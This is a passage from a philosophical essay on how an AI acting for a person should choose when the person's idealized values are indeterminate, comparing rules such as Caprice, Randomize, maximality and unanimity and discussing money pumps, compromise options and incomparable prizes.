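| Make a cheesecake | 80 | −20 | 60 |
| Don't make one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
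| Save a cheesecake | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Let it be destroyed | −100 | 0 | −80 |

Making a cheesecake is 60 better than not making one, and saving a cheesecake is 60 better than losing it. Lowering the probability because we can't follow the future selves' reasons doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since each becomes worthwhile once the probability rises above 20%.

Maximin does produce the asymmetry. The worst result of making a cheesecake is −20, compared with 0 for not making one, so maximin favors not baking. The worst result of saving a cheesecake is also −20, but the worst result of letting it be destroyed is −100, so maximin favors saving it. However, this depends on measuring from the present situation. If we measure from a world without the threatened cheesecake, saving it is worth 80 or −20 and losing it is worth 0, so maximin favors letting it be destroyed. Maximizing expected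 value leads to the same choices from either baseline. A defender of the asymmetry therefore has to explain why the present situation is the right baseline, and ignorance of the true extrapolation doesn't explain that.

Someone who accepts expected value could still justify much of Yudkowsky's caution by pointing to differences that the table leaves out. Filling people's lives with cheesecake would crowd out other things they may value, whereas protecting a few cheesecakes leaves most of life as it was. Some losses are also permanent, while a project can usually wait until we know more. But these reasons give little protection to something that is easy to replace, and they can favour action when waiting would permanently close off an opportunity.

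The same essay partly supports each approach. Yudkowsky wants to define the extrapolation so that approximating its answer is "a question of simple fact", which fits the uncertainty reading and makes expected value a natural rule. But he also says a young AI should not guess when the spread and muddle become too great, and should call a programmer or shut down safely. Later, he demotes his rules about influence to optional features of a pleasant future society. He worries that if the AI started with these rules, people might never agree enough to replace its first design with a better one.

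## How should one choose if the spread is indeterminacy?

Even if neither column of the decision table gives the person's true values, an AI still has to choose what to do, and leaving things as they are is one of the options. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through cases where someone's interests depend on an indeterminate fact.

Williams bases his main example on the machine that makes it indeterminate whether Omega, who comes out, is Alpha, who went in. Before Alpha enters, a broker offers her an investment. She would pay about $100 now, and Omega would receive thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to herself. If Omega will be Alpha, she should obviously invest. If not, she should spend the money on a few last nights of partying. Williams scores her life up to that point as −100, any further years as +100, riches as +100 and the party as +10. The totals are:

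| Option | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose instead that the machine worked by chance. Half the time it would leave Alpha unharmed, and half the time it would destroy her and build someone else. Investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting the offer −40, so she should invest. She should invest whenever her chance of survival is above 10%, because investing leaves her 90 better off than rejecting if she survives and 10 worse off if she doesn't. With the original machine, the numbers in the table are the same, but Alpha has no chances to weight them by. Even if she knows exactly what will happen to every particle of her body, it is indeterminate which column describes her future.

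To see what advice we might give her, Williams imagines making the offer many times to duplicates of Alpha and varying the size of Omega's prize. He considers four patterns of response:

- **Universal acceptance:** Alpha always invests, however small the prize.
- **Universal rejection:** Alpha never invests, however large the prize.
- **Threshold:** Alpha invests whenever the prize is above a certain size.
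- **Inconstancy:** Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes doesn't, even when the prize is the same.

Williams motivates inconstancy by eliminating the alternatives. He assumes that a self-interested person should care about someone's future welfare exactly when that someone is her. If Alpha never invests, she treats Omega as a stranger, so indeterminate survival is no different from death. If she always invests, it is no different from determinate survival. The threshold pattern would suit someone who gave Omega's interests a fixed, intermediate weight. He argues that this fits either epistemicism or a theory that revises logic so that truth comes in degrees, so anyone who rejects both is left with inconstancy.

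Williams offers this only as a reason to explore inconstancy, and he is wary of extending it from personal identity to every kind of indeterminacy. When he later applied his model to conflicting values, such as those involved in choosing whether to give to the arts or to the homeless, he argued separately that such conflicts have the same features. Part of the argument applies to H, whose hundred simulated introductions to population ethics split three ways. An AI that never acted on total utilitarianism would be treating H as someone who determinately rejects it. But the threshold pattern is harder to dismiss here, because an AI that chose the larger population only when the gain in total wellbeing was very large would not seem confused about H.

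### Caprice and Randomize

Each sharpening settles how good an outcome is for Alpha as well as what she should believe about her survival. Williams therefore extends his sets of credences to sets of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function:

$$\{\langle p_1, u_1\rangle, \ldots, \langle p_n, u_n\rangle\}$$

Alpha can calculate expected utility within each pair in the usual way, and so can an AI acting for H. If the AI knows everything about the two populations, the pairs will differ only in their utilities. If it is unsure how many people a policy would bring into existence, the probabilities in each pair can reflect that.

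To choose an act using this set of pairs, Williams starts from the principle that an act is impermissible if it isn't best on any pair. Caprice adds that an act is permissible if it is best on at least one. Williams takes Caprice from Brian Weatherson, whose *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* finds earlier rules for sets of probabilities incoherent and proposes a more modest one. Under Caprice, Alpha may either invest or reject the offer.

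Caprice allows Alpha to vary her choices from one case to the next, but doesn't require it. She could act as if she were Omega every time, or only when the prize was large, and the second policy would bring back the threshold pattern. Williams therefore adds a rule called Randomize, under which Alpha should invest with a probability of 0.3 if 30% of the sharpenings favour investing.

This is advice to choose at random, which Williams distinguishes from choosing to randomize. If you have two equally good cupcakes and can eat only one, the sensible advice is to take either. Flipping a coin is a third option, no better than the other two. For Alpha, flipping a coin is worse than choosing. Suppose the broker offers to let a fair coin decide and adds a few dollars, worth 1. If Omega is Alpha, the flip is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, and investing is worth 100. If Omega is not Alpha, the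 flip is worth −94, and rejecting the offer is worth −90. The flip is not best on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it, even though a random choice by Alpha would lead to the same outcomes with the same chances. Williams finds it puzzling to prefer making the decision oneself, but he sees no argument that this preference is wrong.

The distinction is harder to draw for an AI, because a program normally chooses at random by generating a random number and acting on it. If this counts as flipping a coin, an AI could follow Randomize only by doing something that Caprice forbids.

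Williams also applies the two rules to assertions, scoring a true assertion +1 and a false one −1. An AI that had to affirm or deny that H's values favour total utilitarianism would affirm it 45% of the time. Its users would learn more if it could answer that the matter is indeterminate. Both rules allow this answer if we add it as an option, because it is true on every sharpening that the hundred runs disagree.

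### Does averaging lose its justification?

If the spread is ignorance, the weighted average of an option's two values is an estimate of its true value for the person, and each weight is the probability that an extrapolation is true. On the indeterminacy reading, there is no true value to estimate and the weights lose that meaning, so this argument for expected value doesn't apply. Averaging might still have some other justification.

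One suggestion is to use degrees of truth as the weights. An example from Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* shows how this could work. A bower bird values an outcome by the number of blue objects in it. Pecking to the right creates one blue object, and pecking to the left creates two borderline ones. We might count each object by the degree to which it is blue. If the borderline objects are blue to degree 0.6, pecking left adds 1.2 and the bird should peck left. If they are blue to degree 0.4, it adds 0.8 and the bird should peck right. By the same method, if half of a person's sharpenings match each column of the decision table, A and B are each worth 50 and M is worth 70.

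This assumes that an outcome that is good to degree 0.6 is 0.6 times as good as one that is fully good. That may be true of a bird that likes bluish things somewhat less than blue ones. It is less clear for H, whose degrees of truth are just shares of the admissible extrapolations. These shares change if we count theories instead of runs, so an AI that averaged with them might choose a different population depending on how its builders counted. But Williams can't rely much on this objection, because Randomize sets its chances using the same shares.

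Armstrong avoids the argument in a different way. He treats a weighted sum as one of several legitimate ways to settle a question that the facts leave open, so he doesn't need the sum to estimate anything. Someone who takes this view can average the extrapolations and accept that the weights are a choice. But then the builders cannot claim that the result is what H really wants, and they need a reason to choose a weighted sum over Caprice or any other rule.

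*Very different very adequate outcomes*, which also argues for mixing a person's preferences, suggests such a reason. Losing something they value seems to bother people much more than a gain pleases them, and an AI that maximizes one preference tends to push the others to extremes. A weighted mix, or a smoothed minimum, would then represent a person's overall preferences better than any single one of them. This is a good reason if it is true of the person. But if H would hate to see any of the three theories ignored, a fair idealization should take that into account. The mixture would then be an admissible extrapolation itself, as it may already be in the 40 runs that ended in a compromise. In that case H's own attitude supports the mixture, and an AI could not assume that everyone with spread values shares it.

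Averaging also needs a common scale across columns. Multiplying every number in the second column by ten changes the option with the highest average from M to B. Caprice and Randomize compare options only within a column, so their results don't depend on the exchange rate between columns. This is an advantage if the spread is indeterminacy, since the exchange rate may be as indeterminate as the values.

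### Four rules applied to the decision table

A is worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and 0 on extrapolation 2, and B is the reverse. M is worth 70 on both, and the default S is worth 50 on both. Like Caprice and Randomize, Maximality and Unanimity need only comparisons within a column. Maximality, applied to sharpenings instead of probabilities, permits an option unless some other option is better on every sharpening. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces this rule to work by Sen in 1970. Unanimity allows an AI to leave the default only for an option that is better than it on every sharpening.

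| Rule | A | B | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caprice | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Randomize (equal shares) | Chance of 0.5 | Chance of 0.5 | Never | Never |
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Unanimity | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

Caprice forbids M because A beats it on extrapolation 1 and B beats it on extrapolation 2. Maximality permits M because no single option beats it on both extrapolations, but forbids S because M does beat S on both. Unanimity permits the AI to stay with S or to switch to M, but not to switch to any other option.

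Unanimity is the most cautious of these rules, but its caution depends on how good the default, S, is. If S were worth 80 on both extrapolations, the AI could never leave it. If S were worth −1 on both, the AI could leave it for A, B or M, and it could choose A without giving any weight to the 100 that B offers on extrapolation 2. Unless doing nothing is already fairly good, the rule doesn't protect people from an AI that gambles with their values.

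The rules also differ in how much power they give to an unusual extrapolation. Suppose one of H's hundred runs had ended in the view that an empty future is best. If that run was admissible, Caprice and maximality would permit the AI to bring one about, and Randomize would give it a 1% chance of doing so. Under unanimity, the same run could block any plan that added people to the default, even if the other 99 favoured it. Builders who use these rules therefore have to be careful about which extrapolations they admit, which is difficult because the boundary of the set is itself vague.

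### Is it wrong to compromise?

Williams accepts that his model rules out options like M. He imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. An excellent but expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, no treatment is best if the patient is dead, and a cheap, mediocre treatment is best in neither case. A doctor who doesn't know whether the patient is alive might reasonably choose the cheap treatment, which gives the patient some chance and leaves money to help others. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, then on Williams's model the doctor may not choose the cheap treatment and has to choose arbitrarily between the expensive one and none.

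This result is surprising, and M's never being best does not fully justify it. Under ignorance, M is certainly not the best option either, but it can still be the right choice. If the result is right, being best on no sharpening must count against an option in a way that certainly not being best does not. Williams would explain this by saying that an agent facing indeterminacy has to make up its mind. Once the AI has judged that extrapolation 1 gives the person's values, it has no doubt left to hedge against, and M is 30 points worse than A. But this assumes that the AI must make such a judgement before it acts, which someone who favours compromise can deny.

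The ban also depends on what is in the set. Caprice would permit M if we added weighted mixtures of the two extrapolations, but Williams rejects such additions for the same reason he rejects in-between credences.

A stronger objection to his model is that following Randomize can have a lower expected value than taking M on both extrapolations. If an AI is equally likely to pick A and B, its choice has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on each extrapolation, while M is worth 70 on both. This comparison doesn't depend on a common scale. If we multiply the second column by ten, M is still better there, by 700 to 500.

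Williams can reply that Randomize is a way of choosing, not an option. When Alpha chooses at random, she ends up choosing A or B, and neither is worse than M on both extrapolations. That may be a good reply for a person facing the decision, but it is a poor one for the builders of an AI, who decide in advance how it will handle such cases. For them, installing Randomize is an option, with a value of 50 on each extrapolation. Maximality forbids it because M is better on both. Caprice forbids it too, because an AI that always picks A would be better on extrapolation 1, and one that always picks B would be better on extrapolation 2.

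Caprice without Randomize avoids this objection, because an AI that picks A does better than M on one extrapolation. But it has a different problem when the AI serves many people. Suppose a thousand people have tables like this one, a point is worth the same for each of them, and either column is admissible for each person whatever we decide about the others. Caprice permits the AI to give each person either A or B. Whichever combination it picks, on nearly all the ways of sharpening everyone's values together, about half of the people get 100 and half get nothing, for an average close to 50. Giving everyone M yields an average of 70 on every sharpening. So it is very close to determinately true that M would have been better for the group.

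This partly restores the justification for averaging, since the group can have a nearly determinate average even though no member has determinate values. But the argument relies on counting sharpenings, and it doesn't apply if the same standard of idealization settles everyone's column at once. In that case, giving everyone A is worth 100 per person on one sharpening and 0 on the other, as it is for a single person. The argument also doesn't help with a single huge decision, such as which population should exist in the far future. Williams's refusal to compromise remains coherent there, but the case for it depends on his view that an agent must first settle on one sharpening.

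### When it is indeterminate what one ought to do

So far the rules have treated each option as either permitted or forbidden. But it may be indeterminate what the AI ought to do, just as it is indeterminate what H values. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams asks what advice to give someone in that position, such as the voter who knows that the words spoken to Mary at the party were a borderline case of a promise. He sorts the possible answers into three families.

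The first family treats indeterminacy as a source of ordinary uncertainty. Epistemicism is the best-known example, but Williams rejects it for moral words because of the problem about stable meanings described earlier. He prefers a version that draws on work by Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron. They hold that the world itself can be unsettled, for instance about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, and that we should still be uncertain about such things in the usual way. If this is right, an AI could accept that nothing makes any one of H's extrapolations the true one and still choose by expected value. The indeterminacy reading therefore supports a rule like Caprice only with a further premise about what attitude we should take to indeterminate claims.

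Even within this family, it matters what kind of uncertainty results. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it involves keeping a promise and 0 if not, and it is a borderline case of keeping one. If we treat this as doubt about a fact, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and an alternative worth 0.8 is better. But Williams believes that doubts about what is valuable should not affect what one ought to do. If the borderline case produces that kind of doubt, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent can't tell whether it is better than the alternative. Williams leans towards treating the doubt as factual but knows of no compelling argument for this.

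The second family revises ordinary logic or the usual account of truth. On one such view, borderline claims are neither true nor false, and on another they are both. For the bower bird, we could then count an object only if it is true that the object is blue. Two borderline objects add nothing on the first view and 2 on the second, so the bird's choice is again determinate. But some choices remain indeterminate under this method, and for those the most usable versions of both views permit either option. Williams objects that this is sometimes too permissive. If you have promised the bird something blue, and you can bring a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon.

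A theory with degrees of truth handles this better. You can pick the option for which "this is permissible" is true to the highest degree, which is the spoon. Williams considers this the most promising approach in the second family, although he notes that the matching rule for ordinary uncertainty, picking the option most likely to be permissible, is known to go wrong. On the decision table, the degree-of-truth rule would select A or B, since each is best on half of the sharpenings and M is best on none. But using degrees of truth to weight the values, as with the borderline blue objects, selects M. So accepting degrees of truth doesn't settle whether an AI may compromise.

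The third family keeps classical logic and accepts that the "ought" itself is indeterminate. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, develops a view of this kind for people whose beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on only some, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. She is responding to *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, in which Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person's probabilities are always exact. Rinard thinks both sides of this debate wrongly assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible. On her approach, an AI facing the decision table determinately may not choose M or S, but it is indeterminate whether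 it may choose A, and likewise for B.

As Williams points out, this leaves the person who asked for advice where they started. He proposes that an option is permissible, in the sense that should guide action, if it is not determinately wrong. The voter has to make a judgement call about whether the words were a promise, and then treat similar words the same way in future. Williams defends this, as he did Alpha's choice about the forced labour, by arguing that no neutral observer could condemn it. Anyone who blames the voter for supporting Mary has to assume that there was no promise, which is indeterminate. He compares the result to a decriminalized act, which may or may not be wrong but which nobody will punish.

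### A choice that nobody should make

*Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) argues that we can sometimes criticize such a choice without taking sides. Alice is about to enter a machine like Alpha's and has three options. The person who comes out receives $20,000 under Wealth and $1 under Pittance. Under Generous, that person watches Alice's brother Bob receive $100,000. Alice hates Bob and would prefer him to be poor, but if she is there to watch, a sense of family duty makes her value his money as much as her own.

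| Sharpening | Alice's ranking |
|---|---|
| Alice survives | Generous, then Wealth, then Pittance |
| Alice does not survive | Wealth and Pittance tied, then Generous |

Pittance is tied for best on the second sharpening, so Williams's rule permits Alice to choose it, and Rinard's approach makes it indeterminate whether she may. But choosing Pittance would be absurd, because Wealth is better if she survives and just as good if she doesn't. We can see this without deciding whether she survives.

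The same flaw appears in the decision table if we add an option worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and −20 on extrapolation 2. It ties with A on the first and is worse on the second, so nobody should choose it over A. Caprice permits it because it ties for best on extrapolation 1. Maximality, as defined above, also permits it because no option is better on both. To correct either rule, we can exclude any option for which some alternative is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

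Bales then considers options like M, which are never best but never worst. He sees some force in the case against choosing them, because perhaps it is part of the meaning of "impermissible" that one should never choose an option that is impermissible on every sharpening. He also sees some force in the case for choosing them, because hedging is sometimes reasonable if indeterminacy is like uncertainty. His principle for the first side, Modest, is in effect Caprice with the correction, and it permits A and B but not M. His principle for the second, Cardinal Hedging, adds up each option's values across the sharpenings and selects the option with the highest total, which is M, with 140 against 100 for each of the others.

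He considers a simpler way to allow hedging, which is to permit every option that remains after the correction. This amounts to corrected maximality, and he rejects it because of another example. Bertha, who is entirely selfish, is about to enter the machine. She can take $100 now, let the person who comes out have $1,000, or take $50.01 now and let that person have $50.01 too. If she survives, the split is worth $100.02 to her, two cents more than taking $100 now. If she doesn't, it is worth $49.99 less than taking the $100. The simple rule permits the split because neither alternative beats it on both sharpenings, but the tiny gain hardly seems worth the possible loss. Cardinal Hedging forbids the split because its values on the two sharpenings add up to only 150.03, compared with 200 for the immediate payment and 1,000 for the later one.

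Cardinal Hedging uses the same weighted average, with equal weight for every sharpening, though Bales allows unequal weights. Averaging requires a common scale. Dollars provide one in Bertha's case, but H's three theories don't have one.

An AI may be able to reject bad compromises without such a scale if it can also choose by lottery. Suppose Bertha could take a lottery with a 10% chance of the later payment and a 90% chance of the immediate one. The lottery would be worth $190 on average if she survives and $90 if she doesn't, which is more than the split in either case. Corrected maximality would then forbid the split, using only comparisons within each sharpening. In the decision table, an even lottery between A and B is worth 50 on both extrapolations, so it would rule out a compromise worth 1 or 49 on both, but not M. The rule would still permit A, B and M, and the AI would need another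 reason to choose among them.

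## Do choices under indeterminacy stay consistent over time and under risk?

A rule that permits several options can lead an AI to a bad outcome when it chooses more than once. Suppose an AI holds option A for someone, worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and 0 on extrapolation 2, and a trader offers to swap it for B, worth 0 and 100. Caprice, which permits whatever is best on at least one sharpening, lets the AI accept because B is better on extrapolation 2. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, a slightly damaged version of A worth 99 and −1. Caprice permits this too, because A− is better than B on extrapolation 1. The AI now holds something worse than A on both extrapolations. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader could repeat it with worse and worse goods.

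Maximality also permits both swaps, since neither B nor A− is worse on both extrapolations than the option it replaces. Neither rule requires a swap, so the AI could keep A throughout. But an AI that followed Randomize and made a fresh random choice each time would accept both offers in a quarter of cases.

An AI that maximizes one weighted average cannot lose in this way. If it gives extrapolation 1 a weight of 0.6, A is worth 60, B 40 and A− 59, so it refuses to give up A. With a weight of 0.4, the values are 40, 60 and 39, so it takes B and then keeps it. Whatever the weight, A− is worth 1 less than A, so swaps that never lower the average can't lead from A to A−. The weight must stay fixed, because an AI that moved it from 0.4 to 0.6 between the two offers for no reason would accept both.

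Unanimity is also safe if the default is whatever the AI currently holds, because the AI then never trades A for B. But suppose the trader would next have offered A+, worth 101 and 1, in exchange for B. By refusing the first swap, the AI misses the chance to get A+, which is better than A on both extrapolations.

### Whole plans and running records

Williams describes a similar problem for Alpha, who is about to enter the machine that makes her survival indeterminate. Suppose she invests for Omega's benefit, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half her money. If she accepts, she can afford only a mediocre party, and her life is worth +5 if she is Omega and −95 if she isn't. If she had rejected the investment at the start, her life would have been worth +10 or −90. She ends up 5 worse off either way, although Caprice permits each step.

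One solution is to apply the rule to whole plans. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is not the best plan on either extrapolation, so Caprice forbids it. Weatherson's original version of Caprice does this. But Alpha doesn't know which offers she will get, so she would need a plan for every situation that might arise. Williams thinks telling her to adopt such a plan is as useless as telling her to hit a bullseye from twenty metres.

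An AI's builders are in a better position, because a program already determines how the AI will respond to any input. They would still have to make its responses consistent in situations they have never considered. The easiest way to guarantee this is to have the AI maximize a single extrapolation, such as extrapolation 1. It would then behave exactly like an AI that was certain of extrapolation 1, although its builders believe that nothing makes that extrapolation the true one.

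Williams therefore proposes that the agent keep a running record of sharpenings, starting with all of them. Whenever the agent acts, it strikes out every sharpening on which the act was wrong, and from then on it may do only what is best on a sharpening that remains. Swapping A for B strikes out extrapolation 1, so when the trader offers A−, only extrapolation 2 is left and the AI keeps B.

The record also works with Randomize. Suppose an AI makes a decision for H in which the 45 runs that ended in total utilitarianism favour one option and the other 55 favour another. The AI has a 0.55 chance of going against total utilitarianism, and if it does, it strikes out those 45 runs. When a later decision divides average utilitarianism from the compromise, it follows average utilitarianism with a chance of 15/55, or about 0.27. The overall chance that it follows average utilitarianism in both decisions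 is 0.55 × 15/55 = 0.15, which matches average utilitarianism's original share of the runs.

But later choices now depend heavily on earlier ones. Williams imagines 99 borderline patches running from nearly red to nearly orange, with 100 possible places for the boundary. Someone who sees only patch 91 has a 9% chance of calling it red. Someone who has called the first 90 patches red has a 90% chance of doing so, because only ten possible boundaries remain and nine of them make patch 91 red. He thinks this explains well why people feel pressure to keep saying "red" as they move along such a series.

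The same pressure is less desirable in an AI acting for H. If the AI followed total utilitarianism in a trivial matter, it would have to follow it when choosing between a billion people and a trillion. A weaker record would avoid this. The AI could remember the options it has turned down and, whenever it has an alternative, refuse any option that is worse than one of them on every sharpening. After swapping A for B, it would refuse A− but could still move from B to the compromise M, which is worth 70 on both extrapolations. Williams's record would rule out that move because only extrapolation 2 would remain, and B is better than M on it.

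Either kind of record makes an agent's past relevant to what it may do now. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses sequences of trades to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Such arguments are much weaker if earlier choices can rule out later ones. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley defends incomplete preferences using a puzzle about someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. Bradley argues that this person can still choose rationally over a sequence of decisions, and that the relation between preference and permission is less simple than people usually assume. The trader's offers suggest one reason, which is that an AI may have no preference between B and A−, yet be permitted to choose A− only if it has not already given up A.

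### Paying someone to wait

Adam Elga put a harder case to Williams. The broker gives Alpha a third option: she can take a few extra dollars, worth 1, and choose whether to invest or reject in five minutes. Waiting looks obviously right, since she will have more money whichever she then chooses. But if she knows that she follows Randomize and has an even chance of investing later, waiting is worth 56 if she is Omega and −94 if she isn't, the same as the broker's earlier offer to let a coin decide.

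| Option | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait, then choose at random | +56 | −94 |
| Wait, then invest | +101 | −99 |
| Wait, then reject | +11 | −89 |

If Alpha considers only the first three rows, waiting is best on neither sharpening, so Caprice forbids it. But the best plan on each sharpening begins with waiting. Applied to single choices, Caprice therefore forbids a step that belongs to every plan it would permit. Williams accepts that Alpha should wait and looks for a way to permit it.

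Alpha could decide now what to do in five minutes, which adds the last two rows to her options. This works here, but the broker could make the reward for waiting depend on something as unlikely as a vote at the United Nations, and nobody plans for every such possibility. Alternatively, each sharpening could recommend a complete plan, and Alpha could follow the part that applies to her present decision. All the recommended plans begin with waiting, so she would wait. But then we could no longer explain what she does in the usual way, by her current beliefs, her desires and the options in front of her.

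On a third approach, Alpha calculates the value of waiting on each sharpening by assuming that she will later do what that sharpening recommends. Waiting is then worth 101 if she is Omega and −89 if she isn't, so both sharpenings favour it. Williams admits that this assumption looks arbitrary, since Alpha knows that her later choice is random.

His boldest answer, which he calls mind-making, tries to justify the assumption. He supposes that it is indeterminate both whether Alpha survives and what she ought to believe about it. She also assumes that she will act rationally. On the sharpening where she is Omega, rationality requires her to invest, so she should be certain that she will. On the other, she should be certain that she will reject the offer. The values of waiting are again 101 and −89. After acting, she reasons backwards from her choice. If she invested, she infers that investing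 was rational and comes to believe that she is Omega, so the record of sharpenings now describes a real change of belief.

Williams finds this attractive but doesn't want his theory to depend on it. One problem is that each sharpening assigns a probability of 1 or 0 to a choice that Alpha knows has a chance of 0.5. The method looks even worse for an AI acting on someone else's values. After choosing the larger population at random, the AI would conclude that H's values favour larger populations, and it might tell H so. If the spread were really ignorance, the AI would have treated its own arbitrary choice as evidence about H. A record kept only for consistency avoids this, because the AI can follow it and still report that H's values are unsettled.

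### Does the past matter at all?

In Elga's argument that probabilities must be exact, someone offers you two bets on the same hypothesis, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if your evidence supports a wide range of probabilities, a permissive rule lets you turn down both and end up with nothing, which Elga considers irrational. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga has not established his conclusion.

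In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss argues that what you may rationally do at a given time depends only on your state of mind at that time, so past choices don't restrict present ones. Turning down the first bet doesn't oblige you to take the second, and an AI that traded A for B isn't obliged to keep B. Moss argues that a decision theory for people with imprecise probabilities should mirror the one for people in moral dilemmas, and she develops permissive norms for both. Suppose a woman can either care for her sick father or join a rescue mission, and neither duty outweighs the other. If she stays with her father and later comes to think she should go, it would be harsh to call her irrational just because she once decided to stay.

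This is convincing when a person changes her own mind, but an AI's move from B to A− doesn't reflect any change in the person it serves. Even if the AI was rational at every moment, that person ends up a point worse off on both extrapolations. Builders therefore have a reason to give the AI a record of its past choices, whether or not rationality requires one.

On Rinard's approach, permissibility can be indeterminate. This explains what went wrong without appealing to the past. The AI should have kept A on extrapolation 1 and B on extrapolation 2, so it is determinate that one of the swaps was a mistake but indeterminate which. This fits the indeterminacy reading well. The money pump shows that an AI should not apply Caprice or maximality to each choice in isolation, but it gives no reason to think that one extrapolation is the true one.

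### A dollar in one of two boxes

Chance causes a different problem, even when there is only one choice. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers two prizes that someone can't rank. A fair coin decides which prize goes in the left box and which in the right, and then someone adds a dollar to the right box. If the prizes are A and B, and the dollar is worth 1 on both extrapolations, the boxes contain:

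| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A (100, 0) | B+ (1, 101) |
| Tails | B (0, 100) | A+ (101, 1) |

One argument for taking the right box is that both boxes offer an even chance of each prize, but the right box adds a dollar. Hare cautiously favours prospectism, which Ryan Doody explains in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. This principle compares options by how probable they make each possible result, and ignores which result goes with heads and which with tails.

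The opposing argument is that either box is fine. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A and B+. If it landed tails, the choice is between B and A+. The person can't rank either pair, so they would have no preference after looking inside, whatever they saw. It therefore seems odd to insist on the right box before looking. According to Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Schoenfield accuses people who insist on it of having a fetish for expected value.

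Ralf Bader replies in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that the case for the right box needs only a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some. The right box has a 50% chance of something at least as good as A+, and the left box has none.

Hare also worked out a theory, deferentialism, that permits either box. It lets a person use a different utility function for each way the coin might land. With extrapolation 1 for heads and extrapolation 2 for tails, the left box is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, and the right box is worth 1. Lederman shows that the theory permits many other choices too. For example, Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks, could turn down a fair coin toss that wins her 100 matchsticks on heads and loses her one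 on tails, by treating matchsticks as almost worthless on heads and valuable on tails.

The indeterminacy reading doesn't support such switching, because how a coin lands doesn't affect what someone values. Each sharpening applies to both results, and on every sharpening the right box is worth 51 and the left box 50. Caprice, maximality and unanimity all let an AI take the right box, and caprice and maximality also forbid taking the left. The AI can know in advance that the right box won't hold anything determinately better, yet on each extrapolation the right box holds the better prize after one of the two coin results.

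### Gambles with no better prize

Lederman's own puzzle doesn't depend on which prize goes with heads. In the Hard Game, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles if a coin lands heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks if it lands tails. She doesn't prefer either result to what she has now, so it seems she shouldn't prefer the game. The underlying principle, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance, is that a person may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

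On average, however, the game gives Mira one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would happily accept as a gift. Averages can obscure the fact that she never gains one thing without losing the other, so Lederman gives a more careful argument for the game. He assumes that Mira is neutral about risk and cares as much about the tenth matchstick as about the fourth.

1. A four-sided die gives Mira an equal chance of gaining four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, gaining four marbles or losing four marbles. She should be indifferent between rolling it and keeping what she has.
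2. Now add four marbles to the result that costs her matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that costs her marbles. She should prefer this improved roll to what she has.
3. Two of the four results now give her four marbles, and either cost her four matchsticks or leave her matchsticks alone. Together they are as good as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks for certain. The other two results are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
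4. The improved roll is therefore as good as the Hard Game, so she should prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

The argument uses Independence, a standard principle which says that mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better. Anyone who thinks Mira's preferences can be rational has to reject Independence, reject Negative Dominance, or deny that she can treat each good separately in this way.

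Choosing between the principles is difficult because each has awkward consequences. Mira can either have one marble and one matchstick for certain or take a gamble. The gamble has a 52% chance of nothing, a 24% chance of gaining nine matchsticks and losing three marbles, and a 24% chance of the reverse. Suppose she prefers neither of the last two results to the certain gift. The gamble can't turn out better than the gift and will probably turn out worse, but it yields 1.44 of each good on average, so Independence leads her to take it. Doody goes further in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, arguing that no decision theory for people with preferences like Mira's can jointly satisfy a handful of plausible constraints.

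Lederman's more technical paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), proves that a fairly strong theory can keep Negative Dominance while weakening Independence. The theory values a gamble at the average value of its prizes when Mira can rank them all, and it lets her decline the Hard Game. Lederman still wants to know why Independence should fail for someone who isn't averse to risk.

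Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, extend the problem to choices that affect several people. They assume that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a small raise for the artist doesn't change this. A coin toss then settles the careers of two people under one of two lotteries:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First person an artist, second a banker | First person a banker, second an artist |
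| 2 | Both artists, with a small raise | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of each career in both lotteries, but an artist is better off in lottery 2. Lottery 2 is so better for both people and seems better overall. Yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of lottery 1, because two artists or two bankers are incomparable with one of each. Tarsney and colleagues offer this as an argument against incomparability. The argument also applies to incomparable trade-offs between total and average welfare, the two quantities that divide H's runs.

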